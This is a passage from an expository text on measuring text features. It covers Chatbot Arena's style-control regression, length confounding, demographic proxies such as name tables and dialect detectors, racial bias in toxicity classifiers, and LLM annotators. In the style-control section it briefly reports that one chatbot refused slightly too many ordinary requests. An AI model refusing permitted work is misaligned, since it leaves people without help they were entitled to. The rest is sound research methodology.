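Measures of grammar rely on a part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and a parser, which builds a tree showing which words depend on which. An analyst can then compute the share of nouns, the number of clauses or the depth of the tree. Unlike the Flesch formulas, these features can distinguish a long sentence of simple clauses joined by "and" from an equally long one with nested clauses.

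Taggers and parsers are usually trained models, and their developers have relied heavily on edited text such as news. Some English dialects allow "they tired of this", without "are". A tagger trained on news may label "tired" as a verb instead of an adjective. If someone writes three remarks without punctuation, a parser may build one deep tree and make a casual message look complex. These errors are repeatable and concentrated in the texts of particular groups of writers, so a larger sample won't average them out.

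Repeatability still has some value. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) repeatedly trained the French language model CamemBERT to tell opinion pieces from news reports, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. The models were about equally accurate, but the words that seemed to drive their predictions varied. A logistic regression on textual features was slightly less accurate but gave the same explanation every time.

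Handwritten rules can also be precise but miss many cases. Urrutia, Buc and Barriere (2023), in *Deep Natural Language Feature Learning for Interpretable Prediction*, used features from expert-written linguistic patterns to find incoherent answers to school mathematics questions. 83% of the answers their decision tree flagged were incoherent, but it missed a third of all incoherent answers. Adding a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about each text reduced the share missed to 28% and slightly improved precision.

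### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models, uses length and formatting to explain human votes. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how a user asks a question, gets answers from two models and votes for the better one before the site reveals the models' names.

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o mini ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS ran. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* notes that nobody would expect the model near the top three on ability alone, and describes its distinctive style of lists and line breaks. LMSYS then tried to separate style from content in *Does style matter?* (2024).

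The usual ranking comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model $m$ a strength $\beta_m$. If model $a$ appears on the left and model $b$ on the right, the probability that the left one wins is

$$P(Y_i = 1) = \sigma(\beta_a - \beta_b) = \sigma(X_i^\top \beta), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if the left model wins vote $i$, and $X_i$ is a list with 1 for the left model, −1 for the right one and 0 for all others. This is a logistic regression. Style control adds a list of style differences $Z_i$ with their own coefficients $\gamma$:

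$$P(Y_i = 1) = \sigma(X_i^\top \beta + Z_i^\top \gamma)$$

The program estimates $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together, choosing the values that best fit the votes. The ranking uses only $\beta$, the strength that remains after adjusting for style.

There were four style features: the length in tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), and the numbers of Markdown headings, lists and bold passages. For each one, the difference between the two answers is

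$$z = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{s_a - s_b}{s_a + s_b}\right)$$

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 before normalising, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. Normalising puts the four features on a common scale. LMSYS published these coefficients in August 2024:

| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
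|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When two models are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of the time. An answer with one standard deviation more lists wins less than 51% of the time. These figures assume that each feature was measured in standard deviations, as is usual after normalising. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and formatting was secondary.

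The effect on the ranking was large. Five models had shared sixth place, and style control spread them between fourth and eighteenth:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok 2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

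Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, while OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o stayed first. In the separate ranking for difficult questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. Llama 3.1 405B moved only from fourth to third on difficult questions and not at all overall, although LMSYS says it also rose substantially.

Formatting affects the ranking even though its coefficients are small. Controlling for the three formatting counts as well as length moved GPT-4o mini down three places further than controlling for length alone. Each coefficient describes the effect on a single vote, but a model that puts lists in nearly every answer gains that small advantage in nearly every vote. When many models have almost the same score, this is enough to change their order.

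### How the control works in 2026

The site, which became LMArena and is now called Arena, still uses this method. Arena's *FAQ* lists the ease of adding features as one reason for using Bradley-Terry. Arena publishes its rankings for text, vision, search and documents both with and without style control. The text ranking, the largest of these, covered 427 models and about 9.2 million votes by 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026).

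According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search ranking went back to the ordinary model by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently in search. This implies that style control was the default for other rankings. The difference is also a reason to be cautious about applying the 2024 coefficients to other uses, or to today's models and voters.

Arena now corrects for more than style. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary chats with one model into comparisons between two. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. In May, Arena added a feature for each bias to the regression for all four rankings.

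In a 2025 extension, Arena also counted emojis and had a language model rate each chatbot's tone on a five-step scale. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Grok 3 dropped in the resulting ranking and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Voters may not like cheerfulness itself, since cheerful answers may also be better in other ways.

### Why to measure length in almost every analysis

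The 2024 coefficient for lists fell by 72%, from 0.111 to 0.031, when length was added to the model. Long answers contain more lists, so leaving length out made lists appear to explain votes that length explains better.

In a linear regression, one can calculate this distortion exactly. Let $\beta_j$ be the coefficient of feature $j$ when length is in the model, and $\beta_L$ the coefficient of length. If the analyst drops length, the coefficient of feature $j$ becomes

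$$\tilde\beta_j = \beta_j + \beta_L\,\delta_j$$

where $\delta_j$ is the number of extra words that come, on average, with one more unit of feature $j$ when the other features stay the same. In the running example, a toxicity score rises by 0.04 per anger word. Suppose it also falls by 0.002 per word of length, and that each additional anger word comes with 15 more words of text. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for anger words would be 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.01, and the analyst would conclude that anger hardly matters. If commas had no effect on the score but also came with 15 more words each, they would get a coefficient of −0.03 and seem to make comments less toxic.

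Few features are reliably independent of text length. Raw counts, yes-or-no flags and the type-token ratio all change with length, and features that don't depend on it arithmetically can still correlate with it, as when people use more words to be polite or to explain themselves. Length is also very easy to measure, so there is rarely a good reason to leave it out of the analysis.

A regression often fits better with the logarithm of length, or a relative difference like Arena's, than with a plain word count, because twenty extra words change a short comment much more than a long one. If length enters in the wrong form, the regression can still attribute part of the effect of length to other features.

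Controlling for length is open to objection because good answers are often longer for good reasons. Someone who asks how to reset a router is better off with six numbered steps than with "check the manual", but the steps are also longer and more heavily formatted, so a control for length and lists takes away some of the credit they deserve. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, giving the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which may make it both longer and better. It therefore describes its analysis as observational.

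Refusals make the problem worse because they are usually short. A refusal probably loses because it doesn't help, but the regression can attribute part of the loss to its length. Interconnects found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused slightly too many requests in its comparisons with GPT-4o mini. Some of Claude's rise under style control may therefore come from the regression attributing losses caused by refusals to the shortness of the answers.

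The size of the overcorrection depends on how much of the length coefficient reflects a taste for length itself. Suppose a model wins 60% of the votes with answers that are always one unit longer than its rival's. Subtracting the full coefficient of 0.249 from the log-odds leaves a win rate of about 54%. If half of the coefficient reflects a liking for long answers and half reflects useful content, the fair win rate is about 57%. The votes alone aren't enough to determine the split, which is why LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Until someone knows the split, it makes sense to report results both with and without the control, because the fair figure lies between the two as long as voters reward both padding and useful content.

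## Guessing who wrote a text: demographic proxies

An analyst may want to know whether a model treats texts differently depending on who wrote them, but most texts come without demographic information about their authors. Analysts usually use a demographic proxy instead, a stand-in for the author's age, gender, ethnicity or other group membership that a program computes from the text or from attached details such as a name or location.

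### What "biased against a group" can mean

The claim that a model is biased against a group can refer to the author's identity, the identity a reader would perceive, a group that the text mentions, or a dialect that it uses. A model can react to any one of these without the others:

- Author's identity: many people who learned to type on a typewriter put two spaces after a full stop. Web pages display two spaces as one, so readers don't notice, but a program that scores job applications could learn to mark them down. Older applicants would lose out even if they never mentioned their age.
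- Perceived identity: Mary Ann Evans published her novels as George Eliot. If a program that rates manuscripts gave the same novel a lower score with "Mary Ann Evans" on the title page, it would be reacting to the apparent gender, because the author and the text have not changed.
- Group mentioned: a toxicity classifier may score "The museum has a room on gay history" higher than "The museum has a room on naval history", whoever wrote it. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), an overview of research on automated moderation, this can happen when identity terms appear disproportionately in the abusive training examples.
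- Dialect: in African American English (AAE), "his ass" can simply mean "him". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report that Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Alphabet's Jigsaw, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%. The sentence mentions no group, and a classifier that sees only the text would give it the same score if a white author had typed it.

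A list of group names is enough to find mentions of those groups, and the name on a title page is good evidence of the gender that readers will assume. The author's identity is harder to measure because it isn't in the text. A model that sees only text can't react to the author's identity directly, only to traces of it, such as double spaces.

### Statements and names

The simplest method is to search for what people say about themselves. For their ABCDE dataset, Wahle and colleagues look for statements such as "I'm 34 years old", "I was born in 1990" and "I work as a nurse". They adjust a stated age to the date of each post, so someone who writes "I'm 30 years old" in 2015 counts as about 35 in 2020. They apply a stated occupation to all of the user's texts.

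This assumes that people mean such statements literally. One rule accepts "I'm" followed by a number at the end of a text, so "I'll finally relax when I'm 64" would count as stating that the writer is 64. A bigger problem is that most people never make such a statement. The rules yielded an age for 42.7% of Reddit posts but only 4.8% of tweets, and a gender for 4.4% of Reddit posts and 1.1% of tweets. Wahle and colleagues warn that users who don't state a gender should be treated as missing data, not as negative cases. For example, an analyst can't use everyone who never wrote "I'm a trans woman" as a comparison group of people who aren't trans women.

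Name tables guess an author's demographics from the byline alone. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) uses the name Leslie as an example. If 77% of the Leslies in a reference dataset are women, each new Leslie is given a 77% probability of being a woman. Many tools then choose the more likely label, so they label every Leslie a woman and are wrong for 23% of them.

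The method assumes that the authors resemble the people in the reference data. "Andrea" is usually a woman in the United States and a man in Italy. Gender proportions also vary within a profession. Women make up 56% of the American Sociological Association but 83% of its section on sex and gender, so the table underestimates the probability that a Leslie in that section is a woman. Name tables also miss people who use initials or pseudonyms, and a table with two genders is wrong about every non-binary author.

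Tables that link names to race have similar problems. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* examines a table of given names from American mortgage applications. White people are heavily over-represented in it and Black and Hispanic people are under-represented, probably because barriers keep many of them from applying.

An address can improve the guess. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, describe Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method that American regulators have used to check lenders for discrimination. For race $r$, surname $s$ and location $g$, it computes

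$$P(r \mid s, g) \propto P(r)\,P(s \mid r)\,P(g \mid r)$$

Suppose a racial group makes up 10% of the population, so the odds that a random person belongs to it are 1 to 9. If an applicant's surname and neighbourhood are each three times as common among members of the group as among other people, each triples the odds, which become 9 to 9, a probability of 50%. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if surname and neighbourhood are independent within each race. They would not be independent if, for example, Filipino and Korean Americans, who share a census category but tend to have different surnames, also tend to live in different places.

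### Dialect from location

In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) built a detector of African-American English (AAE) without any tweets labelled by dialect. They relied on users' locations rather than their names, which are often invented on Twitter.

1. They collected 59.2 million tweets from 2013 with coordinates in the United States, by 2.8 million users.
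2. For each tweet they looked up the census block group, an area with typically 600 to 3,000 residents, and its percentages of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people. Averaging over a user's tweets gave four proportions, $\pi_u$.
3. They fitted a model with four vocabularies, one per group, in which each word of a tweet comes from one of the four.

The fitting procedure goes through the words again and again, and each time reassigns word $w$ in message $m$ to vocabulary $k$ with a probability proportional to

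$$\frac{N_{wk} + \beta/V}{N_k + \beta} \cdot \frac{N_{mk} + \alpha\,\pi_{uk}}{N_m + \alpha}$$

The first factor measures how typical the word is of the vocabulary. $N_{wk}$ is the number of times $w$ is currently assigned to $k$, $N_k$ is the total number of words assigned to $k$, and $\beta$ and the vocabulary size $V$ keep rare words from getting a probability of zero. The second factor is the share of the message's other words that are in $k$ ($N_{mk}$ out of $N_m$), with the neighbourhood counting as $\alpha = 10$ extra words. For example, if 2 of the 14 other words in a tweet are in the African American vocabulary and the author's neighbourhood is 80% African American, the second factor is $(2+8)/(14+10)$, or 42%. The words can therefore outweigh the neighbourhood, so the model allows one author to write some tweets in AAE and others in standard English.

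Once it has the vocabularies, the detector can score tweets that have no location. Blodgett and colleagues tested the vocabularies against linguists' descriptions of AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as probable in the African American vocabulary as in the others, and "iont" ("I don't") was 931 times as probable. Constructions like "I be tripping", where "be" marks a habit, were about 12 times as common in tweets by users who scored high for the African American vocabulary as in tweets by users who scored high for the white one.

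Users' scores for the "Asian" vocabulary correlated only weakly (0.29) with the share of Asian residents in their areas, because the vocabulary included Spanish and other foreign words. An analyst who trusted the label would have mistaken Spanish speakers for Asian Americans.

The detector relies on the assumption that people tend to write like their neighbours. Blodgett and colleagues call the census figures a "rough proxy" for an author's demographics, and point out that not all African Americans speak African American English (AAE) and not all its speakers are African American. An AAE detector will miss African Americans who tweet in standard English, and one built on tweets from 2013 will miss newer slang.

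### Trained classifiers and language models

An author classifier is trained on texts by people whose demographic group is known, and it predicts the group from word counts or embeddings. Sap and colleagues, for example, use a dataset that Preoţiuc-Pietro and Ungar collected in 2018, in which 4,132 survey participants gave their race and Twitter handle. The predictions are reliable only if the differences found between groups in the training data hold for new authors, and those differences may have more to do with topic than with identity. If the teenagers in the training data often write about homework, the classifier may label a teacher who complains about marking homework as a teenager. It also misclassifies people who write unlike most of their group.

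An analyst can also give a large language model the text and ask it to estimate the author's age or gender, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. This needs no labelled texts, but it relies on associations from the language model's training that the analyst can't inspect. If those associations are stereotypes, the estimate will be closer to the identity a reader would perceive than to the author's own. For example, the language model may label a woman as a man because she writes bluntly about car engines. If the model being explained is also a language model, it may share the stereotype and err on the same texts. The analyst would then find a strong relationship between "male author" and the output even if the author's actual gender made no difference. Comparing the estimates with what a sample of authors say about themselves would show how often the estimates are wrong.

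### Rare groups and unequal errors

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about half of the people it picks out. Suppose a group makes up 10% of authors, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% (it recognises 90% of the group's members) and a specificity of 90% (it correctly leaves out 90% of everyone else). Among 1,000 authors, it finds 90 of the 100 members but also picks out 90 of the 900 others. With $\pi$ for the group's share of authors, the proportion of positive calls that are correct is

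$$\frac{\text{sens}\cdot\pi}{\text{sens}\cdot\pi + (1-\text{spec})(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.09}{0.09+0.09} = 50\%$$

If a detector is right in 90% of its positive calls when half of the authors belong to a group, it would be right in only 8% of them when the group makes up 1% of authors. Accuracy on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how the detector will do on real data.

The example also assumes that error rates are the same for everyone, and they rarely are. Lockhart and colleagues surveyed 19,924 social science authors and compared their answers with name-based tools' labels. The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of authors overall, but 3.5 times as often for women as for men. It mislabelled 13% of Chinese men, 43% of Chinese women and 57% of transgender people. For race and ethnicity, the best tool was wrong for 14% of authors overall. Its error rate was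 below 10% for white, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese authors, but between 55% and 80% for Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African authors.

More data would not recover gender information that is lost when a name is written in Latin letters. The Chinese names 张伟 (masculine) and 张薇 (feminine), for example, both become "Zhang Wei". Keeping only the confident predictions does not help either. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, a comparison of three tools, found that this mainly excludes people from regions where the tools' predictions are less confident, especially Asian countries.

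These errors can produce a false finding. Suppose a model rates men's articles 10 points higher than women's in every country, and an analyst's sample has equal numbers of Chinese men and women. With the error rates above, women make up 81% of the authors labelled as women and 33% of those labelled as men. The average gap between the two labelled groups is therefore only 4.8 points, and the analyst would conclude that the model is about half as biased among Chinese authors as elsewhere.

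A single correction factor for each group isn't enough either. Black authors with a parent who had a PhD were recognised as Black more often than those whose parents hadn't gone to college, while the reverse was true for Indian authors. A correction that treats all Black authors alike can therefore still distort an analysis that involves social class.

### Disparities measured with a proxy

The Chinese example assumed that mislabelled authors get the same scores as others of their gender. If the errors are related to the outcome, a proxy can also make a disparity look larger than it is.

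Chen and colleagues illustrate this with loans. In a high-income neighbourhood, 70 applicants belong to group *a* and 30 to group *b*; in a low-income neighbourhood, the numbers are reversed. An auditor who doesn't know anyone's group can assign each applicant to any group whose probability exceeds a threshold, say 50%. Everyone in the high-income neighbourhood then counts as *a*, and everyone in the other as *b*.

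Alternatively, the auditor can keep the probabilities and use them as weights. If $Y_i$ is 1 when applicant $i$ gets the loan and $Z_i$ is the neighbourhood, the estimated approval rate for group $u$ is

$$\hat\mu(u) = \frac{\sum_i P(A_i = u \mid Z_i)\,Y_i}{\sum_i P(A_i = u \mid Z_i)}$$

An applicant from the high-income neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of *a* and 0.3 of a member of *b*. The table shows the gap in approval rates under three lending policies. The first two policies come from Chen and colleagues, and the third is invented.

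| Policy | True gap | With threshold | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone with a high income and nobody else | 40 points | 100 | 40 |
| High income: approve 70% of *a*, 80% of *b*. Low income: 20% of *a*, 30% of *b* | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Ignore income; approve 80% of *a* and 40% of *b* | 40 | 16 | 6 |

Under the first policy, the threshold assigns the 30 successful members of *b* to *a* and the 30 rejected members of *a* to *b*, so the gap appears to be total. Under the third policy, the discrimination takes place within each neighbourhood, and the proxy barely detects it because the neighbourhoods have similar overall approval rates. The two estimates don't reliably bound the true gap, which is below both in the second row and above both in the third.

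The weighted estimate is correct if people with the same proxy value have the same average outcome regardless of group. Chen and colleagues note that this is always true when the outcome is a model's output and the proxy uses all of the model's inputs. For example, a toxicity score depends only on the comment, so a correct probability of group membership given the whole comment would give a correct estimate of the gap. Real proxies don't meet this condition because a name table ignores the comment and a dialect detector ignores word order. A probability that is correct for American Twitter in 2013 may also be wrong for a different forum.

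Chen and colleagues also examined about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that stated the applicant's race. With only the census tract as a proxy, the threshold method overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and the weighted method understated them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

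### Toxicity scores and African American English

The best-known use of a demographic proxy on a text model is the study by Sap and colleagues. They took two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for offensive or abusive language, and used Blodgett and colleagues' detector to estimate each tweet's dialect. The AAE score had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the other. They then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its results for different groups:

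| Result | Groups based on | African American | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets wrongly labelled "offensive" (first classifier) | Dialect score | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Tweets wrongly labelled "abusive" (second classifier) | Dialect score | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Average probability of "offensive" on new tweets (first classifier) | Dialect score | 38.7% | 18.5% |
| Average probability of "offensive" on new tweets (first classifier) | Self-reported race | 20.0% | 13.5% |

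The first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%), presumably because the workers had labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive. Comparing only accuracy would have led to the opposite conclusion.

The workers' labels are doubtful. When Sap and colleagues asked new workers about a sample of tweets, the workers judged that the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers about AAE tweets. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. But if the original workers wrongly labelled harmless AAE tweets offensive, the true rate of false alarms is higher than 46.3%, because those tweets couldn't count as false alarms.

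The dialect score doesn't show that the classifier is twice as likely to call text by African Americans offensive. The score's correlation with self-reported race was only 0.21, so it accounts for about 4% of the variation. The last row of the table is better evidence about race, since it relies on what 374 African American and 3,184 white survey participants said about themselves. The ratio in that row is 1.5 instead of 2.1.

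Even the claim about dialect needs care, because the detector relies on vocabulary, and Blodgett and colleagues found disguised swear words among the spellings most typical of the African American vocabulary. A swear word can therefore raise both a tweet's dialect score and its toxicity score. Sap and colleagues assume that tweets in one dialect are on average no more toxic than tweets in another, and say that checking this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

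Other studies found the same pattern. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), who found that classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets predicted abuse at higher rates for AAE. It also cites research from 2022 in which workers with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for AAE as for standard American English, and its "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high.

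Comparing tweets by different people can't fully separate dialect from content, so *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of texts with the same meaning. A program rewrote 1,843 prompts and their answers in AAE, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. On the rewritten texts, 17 reward models, which predict human preferences, picked the human-preferred answer 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored an answer that revealed the number higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

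All 17 reward models also gave higher scores to the standard English answers than to the rewritten ones. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, six models significantly favoured standard English and nine significantly favoured AAE. This second test was weaker in one respect, because its texts had no prompts and reward models normally score responses to a prompt. Still, speakers had rated some of the rewriting rules as only moderately natural (3 out of 5), so in the first test the models may have given lower scores to awkward wording as well as to dialect.

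### Whether to infer identity at all

Some researchers think nobody should make these guesses. Lockhart and colleagues point out that some authors use initials or choose a neutral name so that others won't assign them a gender, and guessing from a name table overrides that choice. They cite research that links misgendering to poorer health and violence. They also note that scholars rarely try to infer sexuality or disability from names, however useful the data would be, and ask why gender and race should be different. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), a critique of name-based inference, mentions that three of its authors are trans and have names that the common tools probably can't interpret.

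Privacy is a separate objection that applies even when the guess is correct. Someone may have mentioned their religion once, in a forum where it seemed safe, and a program can attach it to everything else they wrote. Wahle and colleagues prohibit using ABCDE to profile people or draw conclusions about individuals. The ban may be hard to enforce, since the dataset is public and includes labels for religion, age and location.

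Auditors reply that nobody can find a disparity without some measure of who belongs to which group. American lenders generally may not ask applicants for a credit card or car loan about their race, but they must show that they don't discriminate by race. Chen and colleagues mention that a $98 million fine against a car lender was based partly on races inferred from surnames and addresses. Asking people would be better, but *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* describes automated inference as unavoidable in large studies of historical data, where asking is not feasible.

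This reply is convincing for statistics about groups, since the weighted estimate doesn't assign any individual to a category. It doesn't justify labelling individuals. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* uses names only to describe whole research communities, and acknowledges that names can't reveal anyone's own gender identity or ethnicity. The need for measurement also doesn't excuse a biased estimate. The fine was controversial partly because later studies found that the method tended to exaggerate disparities.

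Often the analyst only needs to know how others perceive the author. Lockhart and colleagues recommend name-based labels for such studies, for example of whether journals treat manuscripts differently when the author's name looks East Asian. The editor reacts to the name, so the label doesn't have to match how the author identifies.

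## Asking a language model whether a text has a feature

A large language model can estimate many features of a text besides its author's age or gender, such as whether an email is polite, whether a review mentions a refund or whether a comment blames someone. An analyst can ask the model about these features without compiling a word list or labelling any training texts. A model used this way is called an LLM annotator. The procedure has four steps.

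1. The analyst writes the feature as a question, such as "Does the writer express anger?"
2. The analyst fixes the permitted answers, for example yes or no, a few named categories, or a scale from 1 to 5.
3. A program sends the question to the language model together with each text.
4. The program stores the answers for each text as a list of numbers, with one position per question.

The answers to $k$ yes-or-no questions about a text $x$ form the list $z(x) = [a_1(x), \dots, a_k(x)]$, where $a_j(x)$ is 1 if the answer to question $j$ is yes and 0 if it is no. A regression can use these values like any other features.

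An LLM annotator can recognise the negation and the idiom in "I can't say I hate this city, but the critical delays are killing me". It can answer "no" to "Does the writer hate the city?" and "yes" to "Is the writer annoyed?" The word count matched three anger words in the same comment, all of them false matches.

### Yes-or-no answers and degrees of confidence

Doctors tend to prefer simple risk models whose weights they can check, but many of the relevant facts are recorded in free text. In *CHiLL*, McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023) used an LLM annotator to extract them. To predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days, they asked it about the ten most common diagnoses, whether the patient had a chronic illness, and whether the condition was life-threatening. For chest X-ray reports, a radiologist wrote 105 questions. The annotator was Flan-T5, an open model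 that ran on a single graphics card, so nobody had to send patient records to an outside company.

Instead of a plain yes or no, they used the model's confidence:

$$z(x) = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.45 and "no" 0.15, with the rest going to other words, the feature's value is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. This value reflects how sure the model is, not how severe the illness is. Replacing it with a plain yes or no lowered the AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a negative one) by 0.02 to 0.09, depending on the task.

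Long records did not fit in the model's input, so the researchers split each one into up to four chunks and kept the highest value across its chunks for each question. A longer record therefore has more chances of a false "yes".

The inferred features predicted readmission and death about as well as the hospital's diagnosis codes, although BERT and counts of 30,000 different words did better. Hardening of the coronary arteries was among the most important inferred features for readmission, but it was not among the most important when the researchers used the diagnosis codes. They suspect that the annotator answered the question about this condition badly.

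A strange coefficient can reflect how the texts were written rather than a measurement error. In one case, a sign of a collapsed lung counted against a related condition that it should have supported. The researchers speculate that radiologists who find something so urgent often don't record the lesser problem. If so, the coefficient is accurate about what the reports mention, though not about which conditions the patients have.

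### Reducing the number of queries

In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) used language models to write the questions as well as answer them. Their method, QA-Emb, turns each text into a list of answers. They used it to predict the brain activity of three people who listened to stories in a scanner, so they were explaining brain activity rather than a model's behaviour. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?", and smaller models answered them for the ten words before each point in the story.

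The full set of questions predicted brain activity with an average correlation of 0.116, which was 5% higher than with BERT's embeddings and 7% lower than with the best embeddings from the Llama models. A selection procedure then cut the list to 29 questions, which a reader can go through in a minute. For one participant, these reached a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.118 for an older interpretable method with 985 features. Both correlations are low, partly because brain scans are noisy.

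Asking the questions separately takes one query per question and text. The stories contained about 159,000 ten-word fragments, so answering all 674 questions takes 107 million queries. To avoid this, Benara and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, to predict all the answers for a fragment in a single pass. It matched 88.5% of the large model's answers, and the average correlation fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. Each prediction of brain activity combined many fragments and questions, which reduced the effect of individual errors.

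RoBERTa can only answer the questions it was trained on. Urrutia and colleagues removed this restriction by giving a BERT model both the text and the question, and training it to decide whether the text implied a yes. In one task, where the features helped to find incoherent answers to mathematics questions, ChatGPT supplied the training labels for a tenth of the texts. In another, sorting the abstracts of scientific papers, ChatGPT supplied labels for 13 questions, and the BERT model then answered 109.

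An expert checked 100 of the answers about abstracts:

| Annotator | Correct | "Yes" when the expert said yes | "Yes" when the expert said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 78% | 89% | 32% |
| Small model | 68% | 96% | 57% |

The small model said yes far too often, and Urrutia and colleagues attribute this to the training labels from ChatGPT, which were mostly yes. They also suggest that the small model corrected some of ChatGPT's errors, because it was 68% accurate, while multiplying its 70% agreement with ChatGPT by ChatGPT's 78% accuracy gives only 55%. But that calculation omits the cases where the small model was right because it disagreed with a wrong answer from ChatGPT. With two possible answers and independent errors, the expected accuracy is $0.70 \times 0.78 + 0.30 \times 0.22$, or 61%. With 100 answers, the difference between 61% and 68% could be chance.

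Newer systems use far more questions. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, generated up to 13,914 questions and grouped them under more general ones, so a reader has fewer to check. For each question, GPT-4o-mini labelled about 100 texts, and a small model learned to predict the answer from an ordinary embedding. A reader can understand the questions but not the numbers the small model uses to answer them. In one of the paper's examples, the search query "what level is blood pressure too low" gets a "yes" to "Is the article likely to be used in academic settings or coursework?"

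The system outputs "yes" when the predicted probability exceeds a threshold. Performance on tasks such as finding similar texts was best at a threshold of around 0.3. Oda and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, the system will output "yes" where a person would say "no". An analyst who tunes the threshold for performance may therefore change what the feature means.

*LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (Barlier and Skrlj, 2026) combines text with table columns such as price or star rating. GPT-5.4 proposes features with a few named values, for example four levels of detail in a book review, and the cheaper GPT-4.1-nano assigns a value to each text. Labelling 80,000 texts took about 30 minutes. Ten such features raised the AUROC for predicting whether readers found a review helpful from 0.761 to 0.837, compared with 0.820 for embeddings. Embeddings did better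 at predicting the quality of programming questions (0.951 against 0.932).

They kept the features that most improved prediction, but a feature can predict well without measuring what its name suggests, as with SenteCon's scores after further training. The most influential feature for crowdfunding success was how specific the title's main noun was, but this feature may partly reflect how professional the title sounded.

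### The Alternative Annotator Test

An accuracy of 78% is hard to judge on its own, because people also disagree about whether a comment is angry. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the LLM with individual human annotators.

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen texts, and so does the LLM.
2. The analyst leaves out one person, $j$. For each text, the LLM's score is the share of the remaining people who gave the same answer as the LLM, and person $j$'s score is the share who gave the same answer as $j$.
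3. The analyst computes $\rho_j^f$, the share of texts on which the LLM scores at least as high as the person, and $\rho_j^h$, the share on which the person scores at least as high as the LLM. Ties count towards both.
4. A statistical test checks whether $\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$. The margin $\varepsilon$ lets the LLM do slightly worse than the person, because it is cheaper.
5. The analyst repeats this for every person. The winning rate $\omega$ is the share of people for whom the test succeeds, and the LLM passes if $\omega$ is at least 0.5.

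For $n$ texts, the test statistic in step 4 is

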